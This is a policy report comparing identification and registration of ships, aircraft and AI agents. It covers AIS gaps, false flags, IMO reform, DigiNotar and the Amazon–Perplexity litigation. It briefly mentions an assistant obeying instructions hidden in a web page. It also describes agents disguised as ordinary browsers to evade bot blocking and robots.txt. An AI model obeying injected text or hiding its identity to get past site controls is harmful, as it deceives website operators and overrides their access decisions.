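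The same threats apply to the permission a user gives an agent. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (2026) considers an attacker who changes the scope of a permission, forges one in a trusted user's name, or uses a valid one with a different agent. In the café's case, the attacker might raise the $400 limit to $4,000. Any of these attacks would let the café owner deny having authorised the order. If such attacks were known to be possible, an owner who regretted a genuine order could deny it too, like the aircraft operator who disowns an ADS-B message.

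Signatures don't help when an agent signs something false in good faith. The assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a web page is like the *MSC Antonia*, because an outsider has fed it false information and it passes on the result under its own name. The wholesaler would need a check that doesn't go through the agent, such as phoning the café before shipping an unusually large order.

Chan and colleagues also worry about IDs becoming common before they are reliable. An attacker's agent could send spam or break into computers under somebody else's ID, and that person might lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system was at fault. They recommend that investigators never treat an ID as conclusive evidence, and that anyone who can see an ID should also be able to see whether it has been compromised. The British navy had a live webcam to show where HMS Defender was, but a café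 owner whose agent somebody has impersonated may have only the deployer's logs as evidence.

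## Ships, aircraft and agents that do not identify themselves

Some ships, aircraft and agents send no signal, though not all of them are trying to hide. A signature can expose a borrowed identity and a position check can expose a false location, but both work only when there is a signal.

Some ships, aircraft and agents are exempt because no rule requires them to identify themselves. Others are unregistered because their owners never obtained the identity they were required to have. The rest have an identity but stop sending it, either for a lawful reason or to hide what they are doing.

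| Kind of silence | At sea | In the air | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | A fishing boat whose country does not require AIS | A military helicopter on a sensitive mission | An agent on a website that asks for no ID |
| Unregistered | A ship whose owner never fitted the AIS it needs | A drone whose owner should have registered it | An agent that its user never enrolled in a compulsory scheme |
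| Switched off for a lawful reason | A tanker in pirate waters | An aircraft whose controller tells the pilot to stop transmitting | An assistant that sends an anonymous tip for a frightened witness |
| Switched off to hide | A trawler about to enter another country's waters | A drone that carries drugs into a prison | A scraper that passes for an ordinary browser |

All of these look the same to a distant receiver, and so does a ship that is transmitting normally but whose signal isn't picked up. *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems* (Ford, Peel and colleagues, 2018) lists three causes of gaps in AIS records: too many ships transmitting in one place, poor equipment on the ship or at the receiver, and a crew that turns the transmitter off. Even an analyst who can rule out the first two can't tell from the gap why the crew turned the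 transmitter off.

IMO's guidelines let a ship's master switch AIS off if keeping it on might compromise the ship's safety or security. The master should record this and the reason in the logbook, and switch AIS on again once the danger has passed. In waters where ships must report to an authority on shore, the master should also tell that authority, unless doing so would increase the danger. An inspector can later compare the logbook with known pirate attacks, but an analyst working from satellite data can't see it.

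### Fishing vessels that switch off AIS

Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, tried to distinguish ships that had deliberately switched off AIS from ships whose signals were missed because of bad reception. They searched 3.7 billion AIS messages from fishing vessels between 2017 and 2019 for gaps of at least 12 hours. They excluded areas where satellites pick up few messages, and waters within 50 nautical miles of the shore, where signals are crowded and ships pass out of range of land receivers. They counted a gap as suspected disabling only if receivers had picked up at least 14 positions from the ship in the previous 12 hours, because a ship that is received clearly and then disappears for half a day has probably switched off AIS.

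They found 55,368 such gaps, and more than 40% of the fishing vessels in these waters had at least one. The gaps hid up to 6.0% of the vessels' time at sea, or more than 4.9 million hours. The estimate falls to 3.2% if at most two weeks of each gap are counted.

Welch and colleagues tested their rule on a separate set of labelled gaps. It wrongly flagged only 3.7% of the innocent gaps, but its precision (the share of flagged gaps that were deliberate) was 0.86, so about one flagged gap in seven was innocent. If that proportion held worldwide, about 7,750 of the 55,368 flagged gaps would be mistakes.

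The rule also missed many deliberate gaps. Its overall score, F, combines precision, P, with recall, R, the share of deliberate gaps that the rule finds, and gives more weight to precision:

F = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

An F-score of 0.739 and a precision of 0.86 imply a recall of about 0.47, so the rule found slightly less than half of the deliberate gaps in the test. Accepting those misses is sensible if the aim is to avoid false accusations, but it means the total is probably too low for the waters the study covered.

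The locations of the gaps suggest some possible motives. The best predictor of a gap was the presence of loitering cargo ships that collect fish at sea, a practice that can help launder an illegal catch. Gaps were also common around 200 nautical miles from shore, where most countries' exclusive fishing zones end. The *Oyang 77* switched off its transponder nine times beside Argentina's zone before the Argentine coast guard caught it and charged it with fishing illegally inside.

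Other gaps seem to have innocent explanations. Tuna vessels tended to stop transmitting near areas with pirate attacks. American trawlers did so off Alaska, where the authorities track them through a separate private system, so they were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors. In one case, a vessel turned off its AIS but left on a second device attached to its fishing gear. The device's track showed the vessel meeting a cargo ship to hand over fish, a transfer both ships had permission to make.

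### Ships missing from public tracking

This method can find only ships that broadcast at least some of the time. Radar satellites detect a ship whether or not it transmits. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) compared 23.1 million radar detections from 2017 to 2021 with 53 billion AIS positions, covering the waters where more than three-quarters of industrial activity at sea takes place. Between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing vessels had no match in the public AIS data. Among other vessels, mostly in transport and energy, 21% to 30% had no match.

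The radar images have a resolution of about 20 metres and reveal more than 95% of ships over 50 metres long, around 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres, and far fewer small ones. Small boats are also less likely to carry AIS, so the true untracked share is probably higher than the estimate. False detections make up at most about 2% of the total. A larger uncertainty is which ships were fishing, because radar shows a ship only as a bright spot. Software judged this from the ship's length and surroundings and was right about 90% of the time. The ranges in the results reflect different assumptions about the mix of fishing and other vessels.

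"Not publicly tracked" covers every kind of silence in the table, as well as ships whose broadcasts were not received. AIS rules vary by country and by a ship's size and activity, and some governments restrict the data that receivers on land collect. Most of the untracked transport and energy ships were in Asian waters with poor satellite reception, so many of them may have been broadcasting.

Some of the patterns are still suspicious. From 2017 to 2019 the densest fishing in the world was off the west coast of the Korean Peninsula, and almost none of it was visible in public data. It peaked each May, during China's ban on fishing in its own waters, and fell by 85% when North Korea closed its borders in the pandemic. Chinese boats fishing in North Korean waters would explain this, but a radar image can't confirm a boat's nationality.

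Welch and colleagues' figure of up to 6% and Paolo and colleagues' figure of about 75% do not conflict, because they measure different things. The first is the share of time that AIS users spent switched off far from shore, while the second comes from a count of ships mostly near the coast, many of which may never have had AIS. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes only 11% to 16% of the unseen fishing activity it studied to deliberate disabling, and most of the rest to technical problems such as poor satellite coverage. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* found vessels that were not broadcasting in much the same places as those that were, with no sign of a large hidden fleet in the waters of French Polynesia or Kiribati. Harsher penalties for switching AIS off would therefore leave most of the gaps in tracking.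 Requiring more ships to carry AIS and improving reception would close more of them.

### The helicopter near Washington

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet about half a mile from Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter's ADS-B Out, the part of ADS-B that sends signals, was not transmitting.

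Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, attributes the helicopter's failure to broadcast its position to security concerns, even though it was only on a training flight. American rules exempt military aircraft on sensitive government missions, and the military considered this flight's route sensitive. But the crew broke a rule, probably to make the helicopter more visible. According to the analysis by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, presented in Homendy (2026), *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the crew selected a transponder mode that should have turned ADS-B Out on about eight minutes before the collision. Army procedures prohibited changing modes in flight.

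The helicopter broadcast no ADS-B signal because its transponder's internal settings were wrong. Investigators found no ADS-B record of it since the Army installed the transponder in April 2023, so it had probably not broadcast for 21 months. The check after installation should have caught this, and the Army had no regular inspection that would have caught it later. The transponder was also answering radar with the wrong aircraft address because of a bad solder joint. An outsider with a receiver might reasonably have attributed the missing broadcasts to military secrecy, when the immediate cause was a faulty setup.

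The NTSB concluded that the missing signal did not contribute to the accident. Radar was tracking the helicopter, and ADS-B Out would not have appreciably changed the timing of the controller's collision alert. The jet had no ADS-B In, the equipment that shows pilots other aircraft's broadcasts, so its crew could not have received the signal even if the helicopter had sent it.

The signal would be more useful if other aircraft could receive it. The jet's existing system announced "Traffic, traffic" about 19 seconds before the collision but gave no direction. In an NTSB simulation, a system based on ADS-B gave its first warning 59 seconds before the collision, with the helicopter's direction and distance. Such systems work best when every aircraft broadcasts, so each exemption becomes more dangerous as more pilots rely on these systems.

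Congress has spent much of 2026 reconciling competing House and Senate bills. On December 7, four committees announced a final agreement on the ROTOR Act. Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, reports that it would make ADS-B In compulsory in 2031. According to *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), a press release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic members, the military exemption would no longer cover routine flights, proficiency flights or flights carrying other federal officials. The helicopter was on its pilot's annual evaluation flight, which sounds like a proficiency flight.

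The bill also provides for annual reviews of the agencies that use the exemption, and for a GAO report that compares its use before and after the change. An exception for high-security missions remains, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). Both chambers still have to pass the agreed text.

### Drones that nobody looks up

A drone's Remote ID broadcast is of little use if the police don't know what to do with it. GAO reported in June 2024 that the tribal, state and local police agencies it interviewed knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA was developing a way for police to look up the drone's registration from its broadcast, but had no plan or timeline for releasing it.

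Compliance is also hard to measure. A Remote ID receiver detects only the drones that broadcast, so it cannot show what share of all drones they are. Measuring that share requires radar, cameras or another sensor that also detects drones that don't broadcast, just as Paolo and colleagues needed radar to count ships that weren't broadcasting. An observer would also have to exclude the small recreational drones that are exempt.

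### What deployed agents disclose

Most AI agents fall into the exempt category, because few rules require them to identify themselves to the websites they visit. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined how 30 prominent agents behaved without such rules, using public documents and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025.

Twenty-one of the 30 agents had no known documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Seven published a stable name and a range of network addresses so that websites could recognise them. Six used names like the Chrome browser's and connected from home or local addresses, which made them look like people. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Companies that sell tools for building agents generally left disclosure to their customers.

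Staufer and colleagues did not test how the agents behaved, so an agent with no documented disclosure may still disclose. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but developers of only four agents made substantive comments. The index also covers only widely used, general-purpose products, leaving out thousands of smaller agents, whose developers have less reputation to lose.

Some companies advertise that their agents can avoid being detected as bots. Browser Use, for example, says its agent can get past systems that block bots and browse "like a human". A ship's crew normally want other ships to see them, because a collision would hurt them too. An agent gets no such protection from identifying itself, and a website may block it if it does.

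### The disputes over Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company, began with an AI agent that did not identify itself. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a distinctive user-agent string, the name a program sends to a website. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out, the string would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it.

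Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. It accused Perplexity of not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person and of refusing to stop when asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026). EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* adds that Amazon complained of privacy risks and a worse shopping experience. Amazon also argued that it had to filter out AI traffic before charging advertisers, who don't want to pay for ads that only software has seen.

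Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Both companies have a point, because a shop has good reasons to want to know whether a visitor is software, but a shop that sells its own assistant also has an incentive to keep rival assistants out.

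In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop its Comet assistant from shopping on Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order and then cancelled it on August 4. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, according to the opinion as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, probably "accesses" Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

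The case has gone back to the district court. The appeals court limited its decision to the facts of the case and set no general rule for agents, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. In effect, the court treated the principal as the visitor and the deployer as the supplier of a tool. That distinction matters for hacking law, but it doesn't settle whether a contract or a new law could require the deployer to identify its agent.

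Perplexity publishes the names of two programs that fetch web pages, and a website can ask them to stay away in a file called robots.txt. In August 2025, Cloudflare alleged that when websites blocked these programs, Perplexity also used undeclared ones that looked like an ordinary browser. To test this, Cloudflare set up new websites that no search engine listed and that told all bots to keep out. When it asked Perplexity about these sites, it received detailed answers.

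Perplexity replied that its assistant fetches a page because a user has asked a question, much as a human assistant would, so rules for crawlers that copy the web in bulk should not apply. It also said that Cloudflare had blamed it for traffic from another company's browser service. The first reply is an argument for an exemption, and it doesn't explain why a program with a legitimate purpose would need to look like a different one. The second is harder for an outsider to judge, because unsigned traffic carries no proof of its source. Signatures on Perplexity's declared traffic would not have shown whether the unsigned traffic was also Perplexity's, since a company can sign some requests and leave others unsigned.

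### Agents without a deployer

Perplexity is a company, so Amazon can write to it and sue it. But if the café owner downloads a free model and an open-source agent program and runs both on a laptop, an order for coffee beans reaches the wholesaler from the café's own internet connection. No other organisation runs the agent, so there is no deployer to issue an ID, keep logs or stop the agent if it malfunctions. This is increasingly practical, because the developers of seven of the 30 agents in the index publish their agent software's code.

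If the program on the laptop uses a model on an AI company's servers, that company knows which customer is paying and may keep a record of the conversation. But the order goes straight from the laptop to the wholesaler, so the company cannot attach an ID to it. The company may not know that the agent placed the order.

The owner could sign the order with a key published at the café's web address, which would help if the wholesaler already knows the café. Someone without a website would need a service that checks who they are and issues a key.

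A government could require agent software to stop working without a valid ID, like the drones that can't take off unless Remote ID is working, but anyone with the source code could delete the check. Websites could refuse agents that have no ID, but they would first have to recognise them, and an agent using an ordinary browser on a home computer can look just like its owner. To keep such agents out reliably, a website would have to ask all visitors, including people, for identification.

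## False entries in registers, and registries that do not check

A website that asked every visitor for identification would still depend on the issuer. Suppose somebody uses another person's birth certificate to get a passport. The passport is genuine, with the state's signature on the chip and a photograph that matches the traveller. A border officer's checks will all succeed, because they compare the passport with the state's record, which is false.

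Authentication can show that a credential belongs to its holder and matches a register entry. To find out whether the entry is true, somebody has to compare it with the ship, aircraft or company it describes. Registries mostly do this when the holder first applies, if they do it at all.

### Tampering and laundering

*Unmasked* (Boling, Kuo and colleagues, 2021), a report for the American nonprofit C4ADS, describes two ways of disguising ships that smuggle fuel to North Korea. One of them, identity tampering, changes a ship's appearance or its broadcasts but not the register. An inspector who looks up the false number may therefore find that the registered length or ship type doesn't match the ship.

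Identity laundering gives a ship with a bad record a clean registered identity. Someone obtains an IMO number under false pretences for a ship that doesn't exist, so that a real ship can use it. The name on the hull, the AIS broadcast and the register entry then all match. Boling and colleagues found at least 11 ships involved in these schemes.

The UN Security Council sanctioned the tanker *Kingsway* in December 2017 for transferring fuel to a North Korean tanker. The sanctions barred it from ports worldwide, and Taiwan turned it away from Kaohsiung the next month. By November 2018 it was sailing as the *Apex*, a Mongolian-flagged tanker with a different IMO number, and it later became the *Shun Fa*. It returned to Kaohsiung under that name in January 2021 and anchored there for a month. South Korea detained it at Busan in May, after almost three years under false identities.

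In the autumn of 2018, the *Kingsway* and another tanker from the same network broadcast the same IMO number for two days, even though each number belongs to only one ship. Boling and colleagues think the Mongolian registry or the port authority should have noticed. In May 2020, the status of the other tanker's false identity in IMO's database changed to "never existed", but the *Kingsway* kept its own false identity for another year.

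According to Boling and colleagues, in the cases they studied IMO failed to confirm that the applicant's ship was real, that it had never had a number before, or that the documents were true. The researchers don't know exactly what the applicants submitted, because those documents are not public. In one case the database listed a tanker as newly built when the ship behind the entry dated from 1986. An inspector on board would have seen its age immediately, but such a claim is hard to disprove from an office because a ship that really is new has no history either.

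A false entry can also help a ship obtain other credentials. The first reported case of laundering linked to North Korea was the cargo ship *Talent Ace*, which South Korea detained in January 2018 after it had used that name for about a month. By then it had obtained a flag from Togo and had reportedly received services from a classification society, a company that certifies whether ships are soundly built and maintained. It may also have had insurance from a German mutual insurer. Anyone who asked for a second document to confirm the ship's registration could therefore have received one.

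### The numbers of ships that no longer sail

Other ships use the identity of a scrapped ship. *Use of “zombie” ships* (Domballe, 2025) describes the practice for S&P Global, which issues IMO numbers. A scrapped ship's number has a correct check digit and a real entry, often with decades of history. The original ship no longer broadcasts, so nobody will receive the same number from two places at once. The practice is several years old, and Domballe reports that cases have increased.

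The status in the register should expose a zombie ship, but only if someone has reported that the original ship is gone. Boling and colleagues found that IMO's records relied largely on operators to report changes, and that some ships had no reported changes for suspiciously long periods.

A ship can use another ship's identification number, even if the other ship is notorious. The Conversation's *We tracked a North Korean dark ship* follows the tanker *New Konk*, which stopped using its own numbers in 2019. For a time it sent an old MMSI that another ship in North Korea's fleet had replaced with a new one. The *New Konk* broke down in late 2023 and may never have sailed again. In June 2025 its IMO number reappeared on AIS in the South China Sea, almost certainly sent by a different ship.

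A coastguard can't solve the problem by treating every ship without an entry as suspicious, because most of them have probably done nothing wrong. Domballe reports that 573,123 different MMSIs appeared on AIS over 30 days, and that only 17% of them matched a ship in S&P Global's database. Another 11% did not belong to ships. The remaining 72% included many fishing boats, yachts and other vessels that may not qualify for an IMO number.

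### Open registries and frequent changes of flag

An open registry accepts ships from owners in other countries. The practice is legal and dates from the 1920s, when American owners began to register ships in Panama. Owners get lower taxes and looser labour rules, and the flag state gets fees. Boling and colleagues point out that a registry run for revenue has little reason to investigate its customers, because checks cost money and may drive owners to another registry.

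Brunila's *Flags of Deceit* examined 807 ships that governments had sanctioned as part of Russia's shadow fleet, the tankers and other ships that help Russia evade restrictions on its trade. Half of those with flag data had flown at least three earlier flags. The table shows how many ships some of the main registers gained and lost. The figures are rounded, and Brunila counted a ship with more than one flag as a fraction of a ship under each.

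| Flag | Ships gained from other flags | Ships lost to other flags |
|---|---|---|
| Panama | 157 | 57 |
| Russia | 80 | 4 |
| Sierra Leone | 62 | 5 |
| Cameroon | 52 | 3 |
| Liberia | 38 | 95 |
| Marshall Islands | 4 | 70 |
| Malta | 1 | 50 |

Many of these ships left long-established open registries such as Malta's and re-registered in countries with a reputation for weaker controls. The exception is Panama, one of the oldest open registries, which gained the most ships. Cameroon has since begun to remove ships from its register.

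The study has no comparison group of ordinary tankers, so it can't show that having had three earlier flags is unusual. In its data, a ship's flag is also often inferred from its MMSI, so a ship that broadcasts a false one may appear under a country that never registered it. Brunila found no consistent evidence for the common claim that the newer registries attract older ships.

IMO calls repeated changes of flag to avoid oversight "flag hopping". The IMO number should let the new registry look up the ship's past, but this helps only if the registry's staff check it and are willing to turn away a paying customer.

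### False flags and invented registries

A ship that no registry will accept can still paint a country's name on its stern. In 2017 the Democratic Republic of the Congo told IMO that about 73 ships were using its flag fraudulently. *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships*, published by IMO, explains that IMO's database now marks a ship "false flag" once the country concerned confirms that the ship isn't legally on its register. The mark changes when the ship registers somewhere else.

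The IMO's database listed 587 ships flying false flags in November 2026, up from 529 in April, according to Schuler's *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (2026). Almost 40 countries have reported fraudulent use of their flags. Some of the countries whose flags these ships claim don't operate an international register, according to an IMO statement in The Maritime Executive's *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together* (2026). Of the 529 ships, 356, or about two-thirds, had no classification society, according to the Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags*.

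The count depends on countries noticing the misuse and reporting it, so some of the increase may reflect better reporting. Other figures suggest a less steady rise. The maritime data company Windward counted 290 tankers broadcasting fraudulent flags at the end of March 2026, only slightly more than the 285 a quarter earlier, according to Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration*. Within Russia's shadow fleet, the number of falsely flagged ships fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June 2026. FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026) attributes the fall to European boardings and detentions, and reports that a growing number of sanctioned ships have joined the Russian register. Those ships fly a genuine flag, but Russia is unlikely to enforce Western sanctions against them.

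Some false flags come with paperwork from an invented registry. Recorded Future's *Cyber-Enabled Maritime Sanctions Evasion* (June 2026) identified more than 36 fake maritime websites, in three groups, that posed as national registries, classification societies, insurers and training centres for seafarers. Iranian and Russian shadow-fleet ships were probably using them, and the report found explicit links to 17 ships, most of them already under sanctions. Recorded Future sells information about online threats, so it has an interest in finding them, but it published the website addresses and the ships' IMO numbers, which lets others check its work.

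In one group, fake registries listed fake classification societies as officially approved, and those societies linked back to the registries as proof of their status. An insurance clerk who followed the links would have found several organisations vouching for one another, possibly all run by the same people. Another site produced seafarers' certificates with a QR code that led back to the site, so a port inspector who scanned the code would see a matching record supplied by the same forger.

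To avoid this, the inspector has to find the registry independently. IMO's database lists the official contact for each country's registry, and Recorded Future used it to show that websites claiming to represent Benin did not match the real authority. But official sources can be wrong too. One classification society that Recorded Future considers probably fake appears on the genuine website of Gambia's maritime administration.

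Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026) reports that fuel suppliers can no longer rely on a ship's certificate of registry when they check for sanctions, and that they risk sanctions themselves if they supply the wrong ship.

### IMO's reform

Governments had complained to IMO about abuse of its ship identification numbers as well as about false flags. Georgia's delegate told the legal committee that owners of substandard ships were trying to use the numbers "to their advantage", according to the Lloyd's List article *Abuse of IMO vessel-numbering scheme and falsely flagged ships continues, committee hears*.

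On December 3, 2025, IMO's assembly adopted resolution A.1215(34), which combines the number scheme for ships with the one for companies and registered owners. In it, IMO (2025) also recognises that it is important for flag states to verify the information about ships.

Any entity, such as an owner, an operator or a shipyard, may still apply for a ship's number. The applicant "should" tell the flag state within a month of applying, so a ship could have a number before the country named in the application knows about it. Flag states "should" review the database periodically and report inconsistencies. The resolution invites governments to apply the scheme "as far as is practicable", which gives a careless government a lot of leeway.

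According to IMO's *Implementation of resolution A.1215(34)* (2026), S&P Global checks the data daily and may contact governments with questions. Every June 30 it sends each flag state a list of the ships under its flag, and the flag state must report any changes. The data then count as verified. The document doesn't require anyone to visit a ship, and it sets no penalty for a government that ignores the list.

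Governments do have one financial reason to read the database. IMO divides its expenses among member states using the tonnage recorded there on June 30, so a country with nonexistent ships on its list might pay a larger share.

The application form asks for the shipyard's hull number and the engine model, and S&P Global can't issue an identification number without details of the shipbuilder and the company. These details give S&P Global somebody to contact, but contacting the shipbuilder would not help if it had joined in the fraud, as Boling and colleagues suspect happened with the tanker from 1986. They had also recommended compulsory photographs, renewed at regular intervals, but the list of required data does not include them.

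IMO's *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships* (2026) advise flag states' registries to verify company papers, owners' identities and the IMO number, and to screen everyone involved for sanctions. Before granting permanent registration, the new registry should see proof that the previous one has removed the ship. It should also read the continuous synopsis record, the ship's lifelong history of owners, flags and names.

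These checks would make flag hopping much harder if registries carried them out, but the guidelines are not legally binding. The checks are also less useful against identity laundering, because a ship posing as newly built has no previous registry to contact and no synopsis record to read.

### Aircraft owned by trusts and shell companies

The American aircraft register is much more selective than an open ship registry. An owner must normally be an American citizen, a permanent resident or a company that meets certain tests. For a company to count as a citizen, for example, Americans must control at least 75% of the votes.

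In March 2020, the GAO reviewed the risk of fraud in this register, which covers about 300,000 aircraft. It found that the FAA generally relied on applicants to certify their own eligibility and did not verify key information about them. The FAA also kept important ownership details in files that its computers could not readily analyse, so an investigator who found one suspicious owner would have had trouble finding that person's other aircraft.

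When an aircraft is registered through a trust or shell company, the entry can be accurate and still fail to identify the person in control. A foreigner who can't register an aircraft may transfer it to an American trustee, who becomes its legal owner and registers it. Banks and leasing companies use such trusts for ordinary business. The register correctly names the trustee, but the trustee may know little about where the aircraft is flying or who is on board. Since 2013 the FAA has expected trustees to be able to identify the operator within two working days of a request, which is fast enough for an investigation but too slow for a controller watching the aircraft approach.

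A shell company, which has no real business of its own, can hide the owner just as well. From 2024 the United States required many small companies to report the people who own or control them to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

The GAO made 15 recommendations, including that the FAA verify applicants' information and charge enough to pay for the work. Registration then cost $5. The FAA agreed with the recommendations and has since introduced an online registration system, which should make its records easier to search. In January 2023 it also extended registrations from three years to seven, as Congress had required. Owners now have less paperwork, but the FAA asks them to confirm their details less than half as often.

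Late checks can hurt people who did nothing wrong. In 2025 the FAA announced that the registrations of about 800 aircraft were invalid because the British-based trust company that held them did not meet the citizenship requirement. The people who had paid the company to register their aircraft suddenly could not legally fly them.

### DigiNotar

In all these cases an applicant deceived the registry or exploited its rules. An intruder who gains control of an issuer's systems can obtain credentials without applying, as happened in 2011 at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government.

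The intruder entered DigiNotar's network in June and began issuing false website certificates on July 10. One of them was valid for Google's web addresses. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on July 19 and revoked the false certificates it found, but missed the one for Google and did not warn the public.

Somebody then used that certificate to impersonate Google to people in Iran, which made it possible to read their email. Most browsers accepted it because DigiNotar's signature was genuine. Google's browser, Chrome, also checked the certificate against a built-in list of the authorities that Google used for its websites. In late August, about seven weeks after the certificate was issued, an Iranian user asked on a Google help forum why Chrome was showing a warning, and the fraud became public.

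Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, counted 531 false certificates. It found that about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, had encountered the one for Google.

DigiNotar could not be sure that it had found every false certificate, because the intruder had tampered with its records. Its service for checking certificates treated each one as valid unless it was on a list of revoked certificates, so any false certificate that DigiNotar had not found would still pass. In September DigiNotar changed the service to confirm only certificates that it knew to be genuine.

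By then browser makers were removing DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities. The Dutch government took control of DigiNotar's operations, and the company went bankrupt before the end of the month. Its honest customers, including government services, had to replace their certificates quickly.

Major browsers now expect new website certificates to appear in transparency logs, so Google could discover a false one without waiting for a user to report it. The Agent Name Service's log could expose false agent registrations in the same way, but only if someone reads it. Google has staff for this, but a café owner would need a service that sent an alert whenever someone registered an agent in the café's name.

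### Who would check an agent's principal?

The Agent Name Service checks that an applicant controls a web address. An LEI issuer goes further and compares the applicant's details with an official source, such as a company register. But the register's own entries may be unchecked. Britain's, for example, did not require company directors to prove their identity until November 2025. A wholesaler could therefore trust an LEI whose issuer had relied on the company register, even though nobody had confirmed that the director existed.

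The three things that IMO failed to confirm would be even harder to confirm for an agent. Showing that the agent exists is easy but proves very little, because anybody can start one. A registry also can't inspect an agent for signs of age, as it could a ship, to find out whether it has been registered before. An agent that a shop banned yesterday and a new one may run identical software. The registry therefore has to link the agent's past to its principal and, if the principal is a new company, identify the people behind it.

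Banks could confirm to the registry that they have identified a principal, without sending a copy of the passport. They already have to identify their customers, and most principals pay for their agents through a bank account or card. This check would catch invented principals more reliably than real people who lend their names for a fee. Like the trustee of an aircraft, such a person would be correctly registered but might know nothing about what the agent was doing.

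Competition between registries could undo much of this work. Suppose that five registries each detect 90% of fraudulent applications, that their checks are independent, and that shops accept agents from all of them. A swindler who applies to all five needs only one to make a mistake, and the chance of that is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

or 41%, compared with 10% at a single registry. If the registries told each other about refused applications, a second attempt under the same name would be much harder. But if one of the five did no checks at all, the swindler could simply go there first.

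The IMO can't close a country's ship register for failing to check entries, because international law gives every country the right to grant its nationality to ships, and the IMO's guidelines leave that right intact. The certificate authorities that vouch for websites also compete, and some issue certificates free of charge within seconds, but browser makers set minimum rules and can expel an authority that breaks them, as they expelled DigiNotar. Registries can therefore compete on price and speed and still meet a common standard if somebody has the power to enforce it. For agents, the enforcers would probably be the large websites and the companies that handle their traffic. They could refuse agents from a careless registry, although they might also be tempted to refuse agents from a competitor's registry.

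Whether a false entry is noticed also depends on whose name it uses. If a swindler registers an agent in the café's name, the owner has a reason to complain, as countries do when ships falsely claim their flags. But nobody will complain about an invented company, just as no shipowner had reason to complain about the identity that the *Kingsway* was using.

A registry would have to look for such entries itself, for example by comparing the addresses and registration dates of companies that claim to be unrelated. In 2019, the *New Konk* was photographed transferring oil to a ship called the *Vifine*. The two ships' owners shared an address in Hong Kong, and The Conversation reports that both had registered in the same month. Neither fact proves fraud, since thousands of honest companies can share the address of one accountant. But a registry that collects these details in searchable form can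 at least use them to decide which applicants to question.

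## What happens when an identity fails a check

A ship that IMO's database marks as falsely flagged can keep sailing until somebody stops it. Identification deters the ship's owner only if somebody can impose serious consequences for failing a check. A port, an air traffic controller or a website can refuse access. A government can penalise the insurers, banks and other intermediaries that serve the ship. A navy or coastguard can intercept it.

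An owner who thinks only about money will compare the gain from evasion, G, with the cost of failing a check, C, multiplied by the probability, p, of having to pay it. Evasion is profitable if

G > p × C

Suppose a tanker worth $40 million earns its owner an extra $2 million a year by carrying sanctioned oil. If navies board 5% of such tankers each year and each boarding costs the owner $50,000 in delays, the owner expects to lose $2,500 a year and will keep carrying the oil. If the navies kept every ship they boarded, the expected loss would be $2 million a year, just enough to cancel the gain. Ports could do the same without warships by turning away every such tanker. The penalty would then be certain, so it would only need to cost the owner $2 million a year in lost business.

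### Insurers, banks and flag registries

In a May 2020 advisory on ships that evade sanctions, the US State Department, Treasury and Coast Guard asked insurers, banks, flag registries and others in the shipping business to watch for AIS manipulation. An insurer, for example, could study a ship's AIS history before covering it, and write a contract that ended the cover if the ship switched off AIS without a good reason. The advisory created no new legal duties, but companies had a strong reason to read it, because the United States can sanction those that serve a sanctioned ship.

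Intermediaries are easier to punish than shipowners because an insurer has an office, a licence and other customers to lose, while a tanker may belong to a company that exists only on paper. But an owner whom honest insurers refuse can turn to a dishonest one. *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, cites Ro Marine, a sham insurer based in Norway that offered tankers cover without the money to pay claims.

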